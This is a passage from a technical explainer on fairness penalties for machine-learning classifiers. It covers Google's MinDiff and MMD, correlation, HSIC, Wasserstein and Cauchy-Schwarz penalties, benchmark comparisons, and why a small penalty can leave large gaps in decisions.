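Google released an implementation of MinDiff in November 2020 as part of Model Remediation, an add-on to its machine-learning library, TensorFlow. TensorFlow's *model_remediation.min_diff.losses.MMDLoss* lists the Gaussian kernel as the default and recommends either that or the Laplace kernel. The add-on also includes the older correlation penalty, according to TensorFlow's list of losses, *Module*.

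The code in TensorFlow's *Integrating MinDiff without MinDiffModel* shows how little the method changes ordinary training. With the batch sizes from one of the library's guides, and false positives as the concern, a step goes like this:

1. The model scores an ordinary batch of 128 training examples. The program compares the scores with the labels to get the prediction loss. It does not need to know anyone's group.
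2. The same model scores two extra batches, each with 32 negatively labelled examples from one group. The program computes the MMD between the two sets of scores and multiplies it by the penalty weight λ.
3. The program adds the two losses, works out how the total would change with each of the model's parameters, and adjusts all the parameters once.

MinDiff adds one pass through the model, over the 64 additional examples. To reduce a gap in false negative rates instead, an engineer fills the extra batches with positively labelled examples. Veldanda and colleagues use this version, mainly to show that the penalty can fail in networks large enough to fit their training data perfectly.

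Only the second step needs group labels, so a company with a million labelled examples, and group labels for 10,000 of them, can use the full million for the prediction loss. After training, the engineer discards the extra batches and the MinDiff wrapper and deploys an ordinary classifier, which needs no group labels.

### How much data it needs

TensorFlow's *MinDiff Requirements* advises engineers to tune and evaluate the ordinary model first, and to use MinDiff only if they find a group with a higher error rate. The method has worked well in past applications with 5,000 examples in each of the two extra datasets. Each example needs both the right label and a known group, a requirement that can be hard to meet. The guide treats uses other than binary classification as experimental and warns that results for the best-served groups may get slightly worse.

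The Adult dataset falls short of this guideline. TensorFlow's data-preparation guide uses a 30% sample of the training file and aims to reduce the gap in false negative rates between men and women. The sample has 2,063 high-earning men but only 385 high-earning women. The full training file has 1,179 high-earning women, which the guide describes as low but enough for a first attempt.

The same guide offers a second way of selecting the two datasets and describes the result as equivalent, but the code mistakenly picks people with low incomes instead of high ones. Anyone who copied it would equalise the model's false positive rates, when the aim was to equalise its false negative rates.

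### The toxic-comment example

*Applying MinDiff to Improve Model Fairness* (Misherghi and Greenspan, 2020) demonstrates the library on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels. The baseline classifier flagged harmless comments as toxic more often when they mentioned Jews or Muslims than when they mentioned only Christians. The sensitive attribute is the religion a comment mentions, which may not be the commenter's own.

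The extra batches consisted of non-toxic comments. The two minority groups had 9,688 and 3,906 examples, which were pooled into one dataset and compared with the comments about Christians. Pooling provides more examples, but the penalty then depends only on the combined distribution. If one group's scores were too high and the other's too low, the two errors could partly cancel.

With a penalty weight of 1.5 and twenty passes through the data, the gap in false positive rates between the worst-served group and the majority fell from 0.024 to 0.006. Misherghi and Greenspan used a threshold of 0.450 for the baseline and 0.400 for the new model to keep the overall false positive rate about the same. The lower threshold implies that MinDiff had generally lowered the scores of harmless comments. The adjustment was sensible because at 0.450 the new model would have flagged fewer harmless comments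 from every group, which could have narrowed the gap by itself.

The example's authors describe it as a demonstration and did not tune the settings. They compare one trained model with another at a single pair of thresholds and do not report how many toxic comments the new model misses. TensorFlow also warns in the accompanying notebook that fixing random seeds does not make the results fully repeatable.

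Google no longer maintains the library. piwheels' *tensorflow-model-remediation* lists version 0.1.7.1, from May 2022, as the last release. *TensorFlow Model Remediation*, in Ecosyste.ms' index of open-source projects, dates the last code change to March 2023 and marks the repository as archived. The notebook still ran in July 2024, with TensorFlow 2.15.1. The penalty takes only a few lines of code, so an engineer starting today could reasonably write it from scratch instead of using the old package.

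### Results on Adult

Prost and colleagues compared three penalties on the Adult dataset, with sex as the sensitive attribute: correlation, MMD with a Gaussian kernel and MMD with a Laplace kernel. They used a network with one hidden layer of 64 units and trained it on batches of 256 examples. At each penalty weight, they trained the model twenty times and averaged the accuracy and the gap in false positive rates.

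| Model | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 84.5% | 0.12 |
| MMD, at a heavy weight | above 83% | below 0.01 |
| Correlation, at its smallest gap | about 65% | about 0.02 |
| Constant classifier | 76% | 0 |

At low weights the penalties performed about equally well. As the weight increased, MMD kept reducing the gap while accuracy fell by no more than about 1.5 points, but the correlation penalty could not get the gap below 0.02. The gap is an absolute value in each run, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel in the average, whereas they may have cancelled for the prejudice remover.

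Only the correlation penalty reduced accuracy below that of the constant classifier. This may be because the correlation divides the difference in means by the spread of the scores, so moving everyone's score halfway towards the same value leaves it unchanged. A heavy MMD penalty pushes the model towards giving everyone the same score, and the best such model is still right 76% of the time. A heavy correlation penalty does not push the model towards equal scores, and can leave it with scores that vary but are mostly useless. Prost and colleagues did not test this explanation.

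The choice between the Gaussian and Laplace kernels made little difference, but the kernel's width mattered more. Prost and colleagues varied the Gaussian kernel's width at penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 5. Accuracy fell slightly as the width went from 10 down to 0.1, then dropped sharply at smaller widths. The gap in false positive rates was smallest at intermediate widths. They found that widths of about 0.1 to 0.5, close to the standard deviation of the model's scores, best balanced accuracy against the gap, and proposed using that standard deviation as a rule of thumb for other data.

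However, the experiment mixes up two effects, because widening the kernel also shrinks the penalty. In the table of widths above, increasing the width from 1 to 10 cuts MMD² by a factor of almost 90 for the pair whose means differ. At a fixed λ, a wide kernel therefore acts partly like a light penalty, which may be why accuracy stayed high. A fairer test would vary λ separately at each width and compare the tradeoff curves. Prost and colleagues left the curves out because they were hard to read.

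They also used these results on Adult to justify the width of 0.1 in their main comparison on the same dataset. The correlation penalty has no comparable setting, so the comparison slightly favours MMD. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) still used a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1 in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, where they applied MinDiff to features drawn from the predictions of large language models.

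### A production classifier

Before releasing MinDiff publicly, Google had built it into several products, including models that moderate content quality, according to VentureBeat's *Google's MinDiff aims to mitigate unfair biases in classifiers* (2020).

Prost and colleagues report results for one classifier in an unnamed product. They set its threshold to catch a fixed share of the actual positives, so flagging less could not by itself improve the result. The protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. Neither penalty hurt performance on the main task.

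This is a large improvement, but the protected group was still wrongly flagged at almost three times the majority's rate. The paper gives no ratio for the system without a penalty, so we can't tell how much the correlation penalty had achieved. The 5.22 also looks surprisingly high next to the 1.05 that Beutel and colleagues reached with the same penalty. Their figure probably compares items with similar human ratings, and that comparison alone had halved the ratio for their original model. The two papers may also concern different systems.

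### From scores to rankings

The other system recommends items to users, and it needs a different penalty because it has no threshold. An item with a 0.6 chance of a click may come first in one user's list and last in another's. *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2019) therefore compares items two at a time. Pairwise accuracy is the probability that the system ranks an item the user clicked above a relevant item the user did not click. The system is fair by this measure if, among items that users engaged with equally after the click, the probability is the same whichever group the clicked item belongs to.

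Overall pairwise accuracy can hide a serious bias. For example, a system might rank three items from group A and three from group B. One user clicks A1 when the order is A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3. Another clicks B1 when the order is A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3. In both cases the clicked item ranks above two of the other five, so the pairwise accuracy is the same. But in the second case every item from B ranks below every item from A, even though the user wanted one from B. The team therefore measured accuracy separately for pairs from the same group and pairs from different groups.

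Ordinary click records are poor data for these comparisons because people click more on whatever the system already ranks highly. So for a small share of requests, the team picked two relevant items at random and showed them in the second and third positions, in random order. When the user clicked one, the pair became a data point. The team used half the pairs to compute the penalty and the other half for evaluation.

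For each pair, the penalty uses two numbers:

- the margin, which is the clicked item's score minus the unclicked item's score
- the group difference, which is +1 if only the clicked item belongs to the sensitive group, −1 if only the unclicked item does, and 0 if both or neither do

The penalty is the absolute correlation between a clicked item's margin and its group. It is large if the model typically gives clicked items from one group a wider margin than those from the other.

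The sensitive group made up about 0.2% of all items. In pairs with items from different groups, the original system's accuracy was 35.6% higher when the clicked item came from outside the sensitive group. The penalty reduced this advantage to 2.6%, partly by lowering accuracy for the other items. In pairs with both items from the same group, which the penalty did not target, the advantage rose from 14.9% to 16.7%.

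The original system ranked the sensitive group's items above other items about as often as users preferred them, but with the penalty it did so more often than users preferred them. Some conflict of this kind is hard to avoid. For example, a model that gives every item its group's average click rate is calibrated, meaning that its predicted click rates match the real ones, but it always ranks the less popular group last, even when a user wants an item from that group. Overall engagement did not change in most of the live experiments, but the sensitive group had so few items that even a considerable loss of relevance among them might not noticeably change the total.

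Prost and colleagues kept the pairs and the margins but replaced correlation with MMD. For pairs from different groups, MMD compares the whole distribution of margins when the clicked item is in the sensitive group with the distribution when it is not. They measured the gap in pairwise accuracy, summed over several levels of engagement. The correlation penalty reduced this gap by 60%. With MMD instead, the remaining gap was 65% smaller still, or about 14% of the original, again with no measurable effect on the system's overall performance.

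## What other disparity penalties are there, and which does best?

Besides the prejudice remover and MinDiff, researchers have proposed many other disparity penalties. Some compare the groups' average scores, some compare their whole score distributions, and others measure any statistical dependence between score and group.

A small example separates them. Two groups have four people each, and the threshold is 0.5:

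- Group A: 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.75
- Group B: 0.15, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55

Both groups have a mean score of 0.45 and a variance of 0.03, but the classifier accepts one person in group A and three in group B, so the demographic parity gap is 0.5. The table shows each penalty's value on these scores and how its computation grows with the batch size B. Explanations of the new penalties follow.

| Penalty | Value | Work per batch |
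|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean scores | 0 | B |
| Prejudice index | 0 | B |
| Correlation alignment | 0 | B |
| Smoothed gap | 0.38 | B |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.20 | B log B |
| MMD² | 0.21 | B² |
| Cauchy-Schwarz divergence | 0.34 | B² |
| Hilbert-Schmidt criterion | 0.027 | B² |
| Maximal correlation | 1 | a search over functions |

The rows use different scales, so only the zeros are comparable. A penalty of zero does not push training to change these scores, even though the gap in decisions is 50 percentage points.

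### Comparing averages

Zafar and colleagues, in *Fairness Constraints* (2017), used the covariance between a person's group and the model's log-odds:

Cov = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − s̄) zᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 or 0 depending on person i's group, s̄ is the average of s, and zᵢ is the person's log-odds. They set a limit on the size of this covariance, but it can also be used as a penalty. In logistic regression the log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so the penalty is convex and training doesn't get stuck in local minima, as it can with the prejudice remover. But groups with equal average log-odds can have quite different average scores, which was also a problem with the 2011 version of the prejudice remover.

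A direct gap penalty is the absolute difference between the groups' mean scores, |m₁ − m₀|. For equalized odds, *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) computes this difference separately for records with positive and negative labels and adds the two. In 2017, Bechavod and Ligett penalised differences in error rates, using distance from the decision boundary as the surrogate.

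With two groups, the covariance computed from scores instead of log-odds equals q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀), where q is one group's share of the records. Its absolute value is therefore the gap penalty times a constant, so adjusting λ makes the two penalties identical.

The gap penalty, which is the absolute difference between the group means, has one advantage over the prejudice index. Its gradient with respect to the gap stays the same size until the means are equal, while the prejudice index's gradient shrinks as the groups get closer. Removing the last few points of the gap should therefore not need a very large penalty weight.

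Matching another simple statistic doesn't necessarily help. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Making Fair Classification via Correlation Alignment*, subtract each group's mean and then penalise the difference between the groups' covariance matrices. For a binary classifier, the penalty is 4(v₁ − v₀)², where v₁ and v₀ are the variances of the groups' scores. It is zero in the example, as it would be if one group scored 0.1 and 0.3 and the other 0.7 and 0.9. Yang and colleagues still report smaller gaps on four datasets, probably because a confident classifier gives scores near 0 or 1. The variance of such scores is close to m(1 − m), where m is their mean, so matching the variances tends to match the means too.

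### Comparing whole distributions

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that scores must move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. With equal numbers in each group, it takes only sorting:

W₁ = (1/n) Σ |a₍ᵢ₎ − b₍ᵢ₎|

where a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ are the i-th lowest scores in each group. In the example every sorted pair differs by 0.20. Like MMD, the distance is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but it doesn't require a kernel width.

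Total variation, which measures how little two distributions overlap, is harder to use in training. Ni and Huo (2025), in *Kernel-based Equalized Odds*, point out that its gradient vanishes when the distributions don't overlap at all. Groups A and B have no score in common, so their total variation is at its maximum of 1, and moving B's scores slightly towards A's doesn't reduce it.

The *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* paper uses the same three averages as MMD. If a and b are the average similarities within the two groups and c is the average similarity between them, then

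MMD² = a + b − 2c

Cauchy-Schwarz divergence = ln(a) + ln(b) − 2 ln(c)

MMD² and the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence are nearly equal when all the scores are close together, but they differ when the groups are far apart. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.1 and everyone in the other scores 0.9. With the Gaussian kernel from the MinDiff example, MMD² is 1.999, almost at its limit of 2, so moving the groups slightly closer barely changes it. The Cauchy-Schwarz divergence is 16 and still falls steeply as the groups approach each other.

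The paper argues for its penalty differently, by proving that for two bell-shaped distributions, the Cauchy-Schwarz divergence never exceeds the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure closely related to mutual information. It calls this a tighter bound. But a smaller value does not make a penalty better, since an engineer can rescale any penalty through λ. The inequality also means that a small Kullback-Leibler divergence guarantees a small Cauchy-Schwarz divergence, but not the reverse.

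Kernel density estimation lets a penalty target the decisions themselves. It replaces each score with a narrow bell curve and measures how much of each group's total lies above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.55 counts as 0.84 of a positive decision, and the smoothed gap in the example is 0.38, while the actual gap is 0.5. A wider curve gives a gentler slope but a less accurate gap. The result also applies to only one threshold.

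### Measuring any dependence

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) checks whether people with similar scores tend to have similar sensitive attributes:

HSIC = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(pᵢ, pⱼ) × l(sᵢ, sⱼ)

Here k is the similarity between two people's scores and l the similarity between their attributes, after subtracting averages so that unrelated variables give a value near zero. If l starts as 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, then with two groups

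HSIC = 2q²(1 − q)² × MMD²

For two groups of fixed size, HSIC and MMD are the same penalty when applied to the same scores with the same kernel. HSIC is more useful when the sensitive attribute is a number, such as age, or has many values.

HSIC's power depends on the kernel. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) defines HSIC as the squared covariance between attribute and prediction, which is the formula's result when the kernels k and l are simple products. That version is zero in the example. Two papers that both report results for "HSIC" may therefore have tested penalties from different classes.

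Maximal correlation, which goes back to the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, is the highest correlation obtainable by transforming the score and the attribute with any functions f and g:

ρ = max Corr( f(score), g(attribute) )

The measure is zero only if score and attribute are independent. In the example it is 1, because a function can map all of A's scores to 0 and all of B's to 1. It would also be 1 if everyone in A scored 0.300 and everyone in B scored 0.301, even though no sensible threshold would separate them. It detects every dependence but ignores the size of the difference in scores. Searching over functions also takes a lot of computation; Grari, Lamprier and Detyniecki (2020) trained extra neural networks to do it.

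Rényi-type information replaces the logarithm in mutual information with a power. One version is Σ Pr[y, s]² / (Pr[y] Pr[s]) − 1. For a yes-or-no class and two groups, this is the squared correlation between class and group. If training computes it from scores, as the prejudice remover does, it is again zero in the example.

### Numerical attributes and numerical predictions

A penalty on correlation can miss large disparities when the attribute is a number. If a model's predictions are high for the young and the old but low for the middle-aged, the correlation between predictions and age can be zero.

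*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) penalises the variance of the average prediction across values of the attribute. A second neural network estimates that average and must be updated as the main model changes. An older method estimates it on a grid, which becomes impossible as the number of attributes grows. Ten attributes with 18 grid values each would need 3.57 trillion points.

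In a simulation where the average prediction depended nonlinearly on the attribute, the correlation penalty and the tested form of HSIC could not detect the dependence. HSIC did much better on real data, where the task was to predict violent crime in 1,994 US communities, with ten demographic percentages as the sensitive attributes. HSIC and the two versions of the new method gave the best tradeoffs between prediction error and disparity over most of the range. The correlation penalty reached the smallest disparity, but with much larger prediction errors.

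Petrulionyte and colleagues equalise only averages, because forcing whole distributions to match can reduce accuracy even when the averages are already equal. That is reasonable if the prediction is itself the outcome, such as a recommended salary, but it is a poor fit for a lender that applies a threshold, as the example above shows.

For numerical predictions, the choice of distance also determines whose predictions change most. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, work this out for two groups, using limits on three Wasserstein distances. Suppose a model recommends salaries that are $1,000 higher for men at the bottom of the pay range, $3,000 higher in the middle and $5,000 higher at the top. These made-up figures show the pattern:

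| Distance limited | Effect | Bottom | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W₂ (root mean square) | shrinks every difference by the same share | $500 | $1,500 | $2,500 |
| W₁ (average) | takes the same amount off each, down to zero | $0 | $1,500 | $3,500 |
| W∞ (largest difference) | caps the largest ones | $1,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) reports that a squared W₂ penalty produces a compromise across the whole population, while a total variation penalty enforces parity for only some people.

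### Several groups at once

Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, predicted which patients would develop kidney failure within the next year. Their data covered 67,901 high-risk patients, of whom 2,817 did. A missed case is worse than a false alarm here, so they compared true positive rates, also called sensitivity. White patients were the reference group, and each other group g had its own penalty:

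λ_g × n_g × (TPR_white − TPR_g)

where n_g is the group's size and training computes the true positive rates (TPR) from scores.

Because the penalty has no absolute value, it is equivalent to reweighting the patients. With a penalty weight of 0.1 for Black patients and none for the others, each Black patient who develops kidney failure counts about 2.4 times in training, and each white patient who develops it counts about 0.6 times. The lack of an absolute value also means that a penalty can be too heavy, because it keeps pushing the group's rate up after it matches the rate for white patients. The team therefore drew sets of weights at random and used cross-validation to pick the set with the best combined score for accuracy and fairness.

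That combined score requires a way to add up unfairness across groups, and the choice made a big difference:

| Unfairness across groups | Sensitivity | Gap, Black | Gap, Hispanic non-white | Gap, Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Average weighted by group size | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Simple average, lighter emphasis on fairness | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
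| Simple average, heavier emphasis on fairness | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Weighting by size removed the gaps for the two larger groups without reducing sensitivity, but most of the gaps remained for Asian patients, who made up 2% of the sample. Giving each group equal weight helped them, but the model then missed more cases overall. Accuracy was 0.95 in the first three rows and 0.90 in the last, but it is of little use here, since a model that predicted kidney failure for nobody would be 96% accurate.

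These gaps are also uncertain. Only about 100 Asian patients in the data developed kidney failure, so their true positive rate has a standard error of about four percentage points. The paper's breakdown of the unpenalised model shows the same true positive rate, 0.38, for Black and white patients, which doesn't fit the gap of 0.06 in its main results.

The groups in this study can overlap, and the team knew who belonged to each. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) covers the case where the attribute was not recorded. Its method estimates each person's probability of belonging to each group from the other features, then penalises the correlation between those probabilities and the predictions.

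### Parity at each income level

Equal approval rates overall can hide unequal treatment of similar people. Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport*, give this example:

| Income | Men approved | Women approved | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
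| Low | 40% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| Overall | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Demographic parity can hold overall even if men are 20 percentage points more likely than women to get a loan at every income level. Conditional demographic parity requires equal approval rates within each level.

The team proposed two penalties for this. FairLeap computes the Wasserstein distance between men's and women's scores at each income level and averages the results. FairBiT uses a bi-causal transport distance, which matches the two groups' incomes and then compares the scores at the matched levels. It heavily penalises matching people whose incomes differ, so such matches are made only when unavoidable.

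In the loan example, FairBiT often has to match people at different income levels. Sixty percent of women but only 10% of men have high incomes, so at least half of the women are matched with men at another level. FairBiT then penalises differences between, say, high-income women and low-income men, which conditional parity allows. FairLeap compares people only within levels, which avoids this problem and takes less computation. However, it needs enough men and women at each level to compare.

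Ghassemi and colleagues tested both methods on two classification tasks, including Adult, and two regression tasks. FairBiT, which was built to reduce the transport-based disparity, had models on the best observed tradeoff curve for that measure on all four datasets. The version of FairLeap that penalises the simple average over levels did the same when disparity was measured by that average.

Even conditional parity doesn't account for how much rejected applicants must change to be approved. In *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions*, Fang, Chen and Ansell (2026) found that rejected women needed larger changes to their finances than rejected men to get a mortgage, even when standard fairness criteria were satisfied. Penalising this difference in effort more than halved it, with modest changes in predictive performance.

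### Head-to-head tests

No penalty does best on every dataset, and published rankings contradict each other. The *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* paper has the most direct comparison. This table gives accuracy and the demographic parity gap between men and women, both in percent and averaged over ten runs. COMPAS contains records of criminal defendants, with reoffending as the label. ACS Income is one of the datasets Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult.

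| Penalty | Adult | COMPAS | ACS Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 / 16.5 | 66.9 / 13.2 | 82.0 / 10.3 |
| Gap in mean scores | 82.4 / 1.3 | 64.2 / 5.8 | 81.3 / 1.0 |
| MMD | 81.9 / 2.5 | 64.8 / 3.1 | 80.9 / 2.5 |
| HSIC | 82.9 / 2.7 | 63.2 / 1.8 | 81.4 / 1.5 |
| Prejudice remover | 81.8 / 0.7 | 65.0 / 3.9 | 80.0 / 0.4 |
| Cauchy-Schwarz | 83.3 / 2.4 | 64.3 / 1.3 | 81.9 / 0.8 |

The prejudice remover, here attached to a neural network, has the smallest gap on Adult and ACS Income, and Cauchy-Schwarz has the smallest on COMPAS. Cauchy-Schwarz is the most accurate of the penalties on Adult and ACS Income, and no other penalty in the table beats it on both accuracy and gap. But when race is the attribute on ACS Income, the simple gap penalty does beat it on both, with an accuracy of 81.3% against 80.8% and a gap of 0.6 against 0.8.

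Each entry is a single point on a tradeoff curve, so a smaller gap may reflect a heavier penalty weight. Many of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. On Adult, for example, the gaps for the simple gap penalty and Cauchy-Schwarz have standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.85. The MMD penalty in the table compares the network's internal representations of the two groups, while MinDiff compares their scores, so the MMD row is not a test of MinDiff.

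The new Cauchy-Schwarz penalty's most striking result is on equality of opportunity. On the Adult dataset, it reduced the gap in true positive rates from 8.4 points to about 2.3, while the other four penalties increased it to between 12 and 20. Its formula doesn't explain the difference, because it compares the groups' scores without regard to the labels, much as the others do. Someone other than the penalty's inventors should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result.

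Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), who had no penalty of their own to promote, compared gap penalties, the prejudice remover, HSIC and adversarial methods in *FFB*, using 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. HSIC gave the best tradeoffs overall, especially on tabular data, but did worse on images. This indirectly supports MinDiff, because HSIC and MMD are closely related when there are two groups. But in the Cauchy-Schwarz paper, HSIC never has the smallest gap, and on Adult with race as the attribute, its gap of 7.9 points is the largest of the five penalties.

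Han and colleagues also found that several popular datasets are poor tests. On German Credit, which has only 1,000 records, an ordinary model's gap between men and women was 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. On the ACS task about moving house, the gap was only 0.2 points, which left almost nothing to reduce. Accuracy is also hard to compare between papers, since the published figures they collected for Adult differed by up to 17 points. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) adds that comparative studies tend to reuse the same few datasets, and cites a 2019 comparison whose results depended on how the researchers split the data for training and testing.

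Tuning may matter as much as the choice of penalty. People who propose a method know how to tune it well and have less reason to tune the methods they compare it with. *OT-FairBoost* (2026), which adds a Wasserstein penalty to a model made of many small decision trees, limits this problem by trying 100 random configurations of every model.

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, criticise *FFB* for too little tuning. They used more than 10,000 GPU hours on seven image datasets and tuned each method separately on each dataset. They found that many fairness methods do not reliably beat a well-tuned ordinary model. Their benchmark includes two disparity penalties, a gap penalty and a newer one called MCDP. Both usually improved parity but often reduced accuracy. When the task was to recognise wavy hair in celebrity photographs,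 the gap penalty raised the parity score from 67 to 76 (higher is fairer) and lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.6%. MCDP raised parity to 93 but lowered accuracy to 80.3%.

Tan and colleagues report that MCDP had the better parity score on four of the seven datasets and the gap penalty on the other three. They chose which trained models to report by comparing accuracy in each group. Neither penalty targets that accuracy, so other settings might have given better parity.

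## Why can a small penalty leave a large gap in decisions?

Fairness criteria compare decisions, but a penalty acts on scores, because applying a threshold leaves no useful gradient for training. Training can therefore bring the penalty close to zero without changing anyone's decision.

### Squeezing the scores together

Take the scores from the MinDiff example again, {0.2, 0.4} in one group and {0.6, 0.8} in the other. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier rejects everyone in the first group and accepts everyone in the second, so the demographic parity gap is 1. Now pull every score ten times closer to 0.5, which gives {0.47, 0.49} and {0.51, 0.53}. With the same kernel as before:

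- Within each group: (1 + 1 + 0.995 + 0.995) / 4 = 0.998
- Between the groups: (0.980 + 0.956 + 0.995 + 0.980) / 4 = 0.978
- MMD² = 0.998 + 0.998 − 2 × 0.978 = 0.04

MMD² has fallen from 1.16 to 0.04, but every decision is the same as before. The difference in mean scores has also fallen, from 0.40 to 0.04, and the prejudice index from 0.082 to 0.0008. Any penalty that varies continuously with the scores, and equals zero when everyone has the same score, can fall like this while the decisions stay the same. The correlation penalty does not have this weakness, but it has the other faults described earlier.

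Squeezing the scores raises the prediction loss, usually log loss, only slightly. If the original scores are the true probabilities, the average log loss rises by 0.087, from 0.587 to 0.674. The penalty falls by 1.12, so the squeezed scores have a lower total loss at any penalty weight above about 0.08. Even giving everyone a score of exactly 0.5 raises the average log loss only to 0.693.

A flexible model can do better by giving both groups the scores {0.4, 0.6}. This has a loss of 0.673, brings MMD² to zero and closes the gap in decisions, since one person in each group is now above the threshold. But it requires features that let the model raise one group's scores relative to the other's. If the model has only one feature, and that feature places everyone in the first group below everyone in the second, its main option is squeezing.

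In real data the scores tend to collapse towards the overall share of positives, not towards 0.5. On Adult that share is about 0.24, so squeezing the scores moves people below the threshold, and the gap narrows because hardly anyone gets a positive decision. For example, Kamishima and colleagues tested the prejudice remover in a 2017 paper on a version of Adult with 15,696 records. At η = 30 it classed only 5% of people as high earners, when the true share was 23.5%.

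Squeezing the scores together cannot alone explain every good result. It keeps the scores in the same order, so it does not change the decisions of a system whose threshold moves with them. The production classifier of Prost and colleagues had such a threshold, so MMD must have lowered its ratio of false positive rates by changing the order of the scores.

### Model-based and actual independence

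In a 2017 paper, Kamishima's team tried to explain why two-naive-Bayes had outperformed their own prejudice remover. Their answer depends on the difference between two kinds of independence. A model has model-based independence if the predicted class would be independent of the group when each person's class is drawn at random using the model's probabilities. It has actual independence if the decisions made with the model are independent of the group. A lender approves everyone above a threshold rather than deciding at random, so only actual independence matters to the applicants.

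They illustrate the difference with a model that has a single yes-or-no feature. With their parameters and an overall share of positives of 40%, the scores are:

| | Score with the feature | Score without it | Mean score | Accepted at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.63 (32% of people) | 0.29 (68%) | 0.40 | 32% |
| Group 1 | 0.47 (34%) | 0.36 (66%) | 0.40 | 0% |

Under the model's probabilities, the class is independent of the group, so the prejudice index is zero. But the classifier accepts 32% of one group and nobody in the other. With these parameters, the groups' acceptance rates match only if the share of positives is exactly 50%, or so low or high that everyone gets the same decision.

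The mismatch has two causes, thresholds and what Kamishima and colleagues call model bias. A naive Bayes model calculates each group's rate of positives from its own simplified description of the population. If that description is wrong, the rates do not match those of the real applicants. The prejudice remover averages over real training records, so it has only the threshold problem.

To test this explanation, the team built versions of each method that compute independence from decisions. They used the Adult dataset and a Dutch census dataset of 60,420 people, where the task is to predict whether someone has a high-income profession. Sex was the sensitive attribute in both. CV is the Calders-Verwer score.

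| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult CV | Dutch accuracy | Dutch CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.172 | 0.819 | 0.171 |
| Prejudice remover on scores | 0.814 | 0.056 | 0.790 | 0.161 |
| Prejudice remover on decisions | 0.828 | 0.008 | 0.716 | 0.001 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.820 | 0.348 | 0.787 | 0.159 |
| Naive Bayes, model-based independence | 0.820 | 0.160 | 0.808 | 0.346 |
| Naive Bayes, actual independence | 0.837 | 0.002 | 0.765 | −0.002 |

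Making the naive Bayes model's probabilities independent of the sensitive attribute more than doubled the gap in its decisions on the Dutch data, to 0.346. Requiring the decisions themselves to be independent of the attribute removed the gap.

The two prejudice removers are harder to compare because they differed in both training method and penalty weight. The version that works on decisions has no gradient, so the team trained it with Powell's method, a search procedure that doesn't need one but would be impractical for a large network. They also gave it a weight of 10,000. The original had a weight of 30, and it put everyone in one class at weights above 100. On the Dutch data, the new version was ten points less accurate than logistic regression.

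In another test, on artificial data for which the team knew the fair labels, the two versions differed only slightly. The average gap was 0.033 for the original and 0.020 for the new version, and the original agreed with the fair labels slightly more often (92.0% against 90.6%).

### Relaxations that are too loose

Many in-processing methods replace the decision with a convex function of the log-odds, so that training can find the true minimum. Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, examined several of these relaxations and found that a classifier can satisfy one perfectly and still be very unfair.

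The simplest relaxation is linear. It compares the groups' average log-odds, as the covariance of Zafar and colleagues does. Adding a constant to everyone's log-odds doesn't change the difference between the averages, but it can change many decisions. For example, suppose group A has log-odds {−3, 1, 1, 1} and group B has {3, −1, −1, −1}. Both averages are zero, but a classifier that accepts people with positive log-odds accepts 75% of A and 25% of B. If everyone's log-odds rise by 2, it accepts 75% of A and all of B. The relaxed gap is zero in both cases, while the gap in acceptance rates goes from 50 points in A's favour to 25 points in B's.

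The problem is worse with flexible models. Suppose each group has 100 people and A's average log-odds are 0.5 higher than B's. Raising the log-odds of one already accepted person in B by 50 closes the relaxed gap without changing any decisions. If that person's label is positive, the prediction loss doesn't rise either. Only a complex model can single out one person like this. Lohaus and colleagues trained flexible classifiers on 1,000 records from Adult and found that tightening the fairness limit had no effect on the gap in decisions unless they also penalised complexity fairly heavily.

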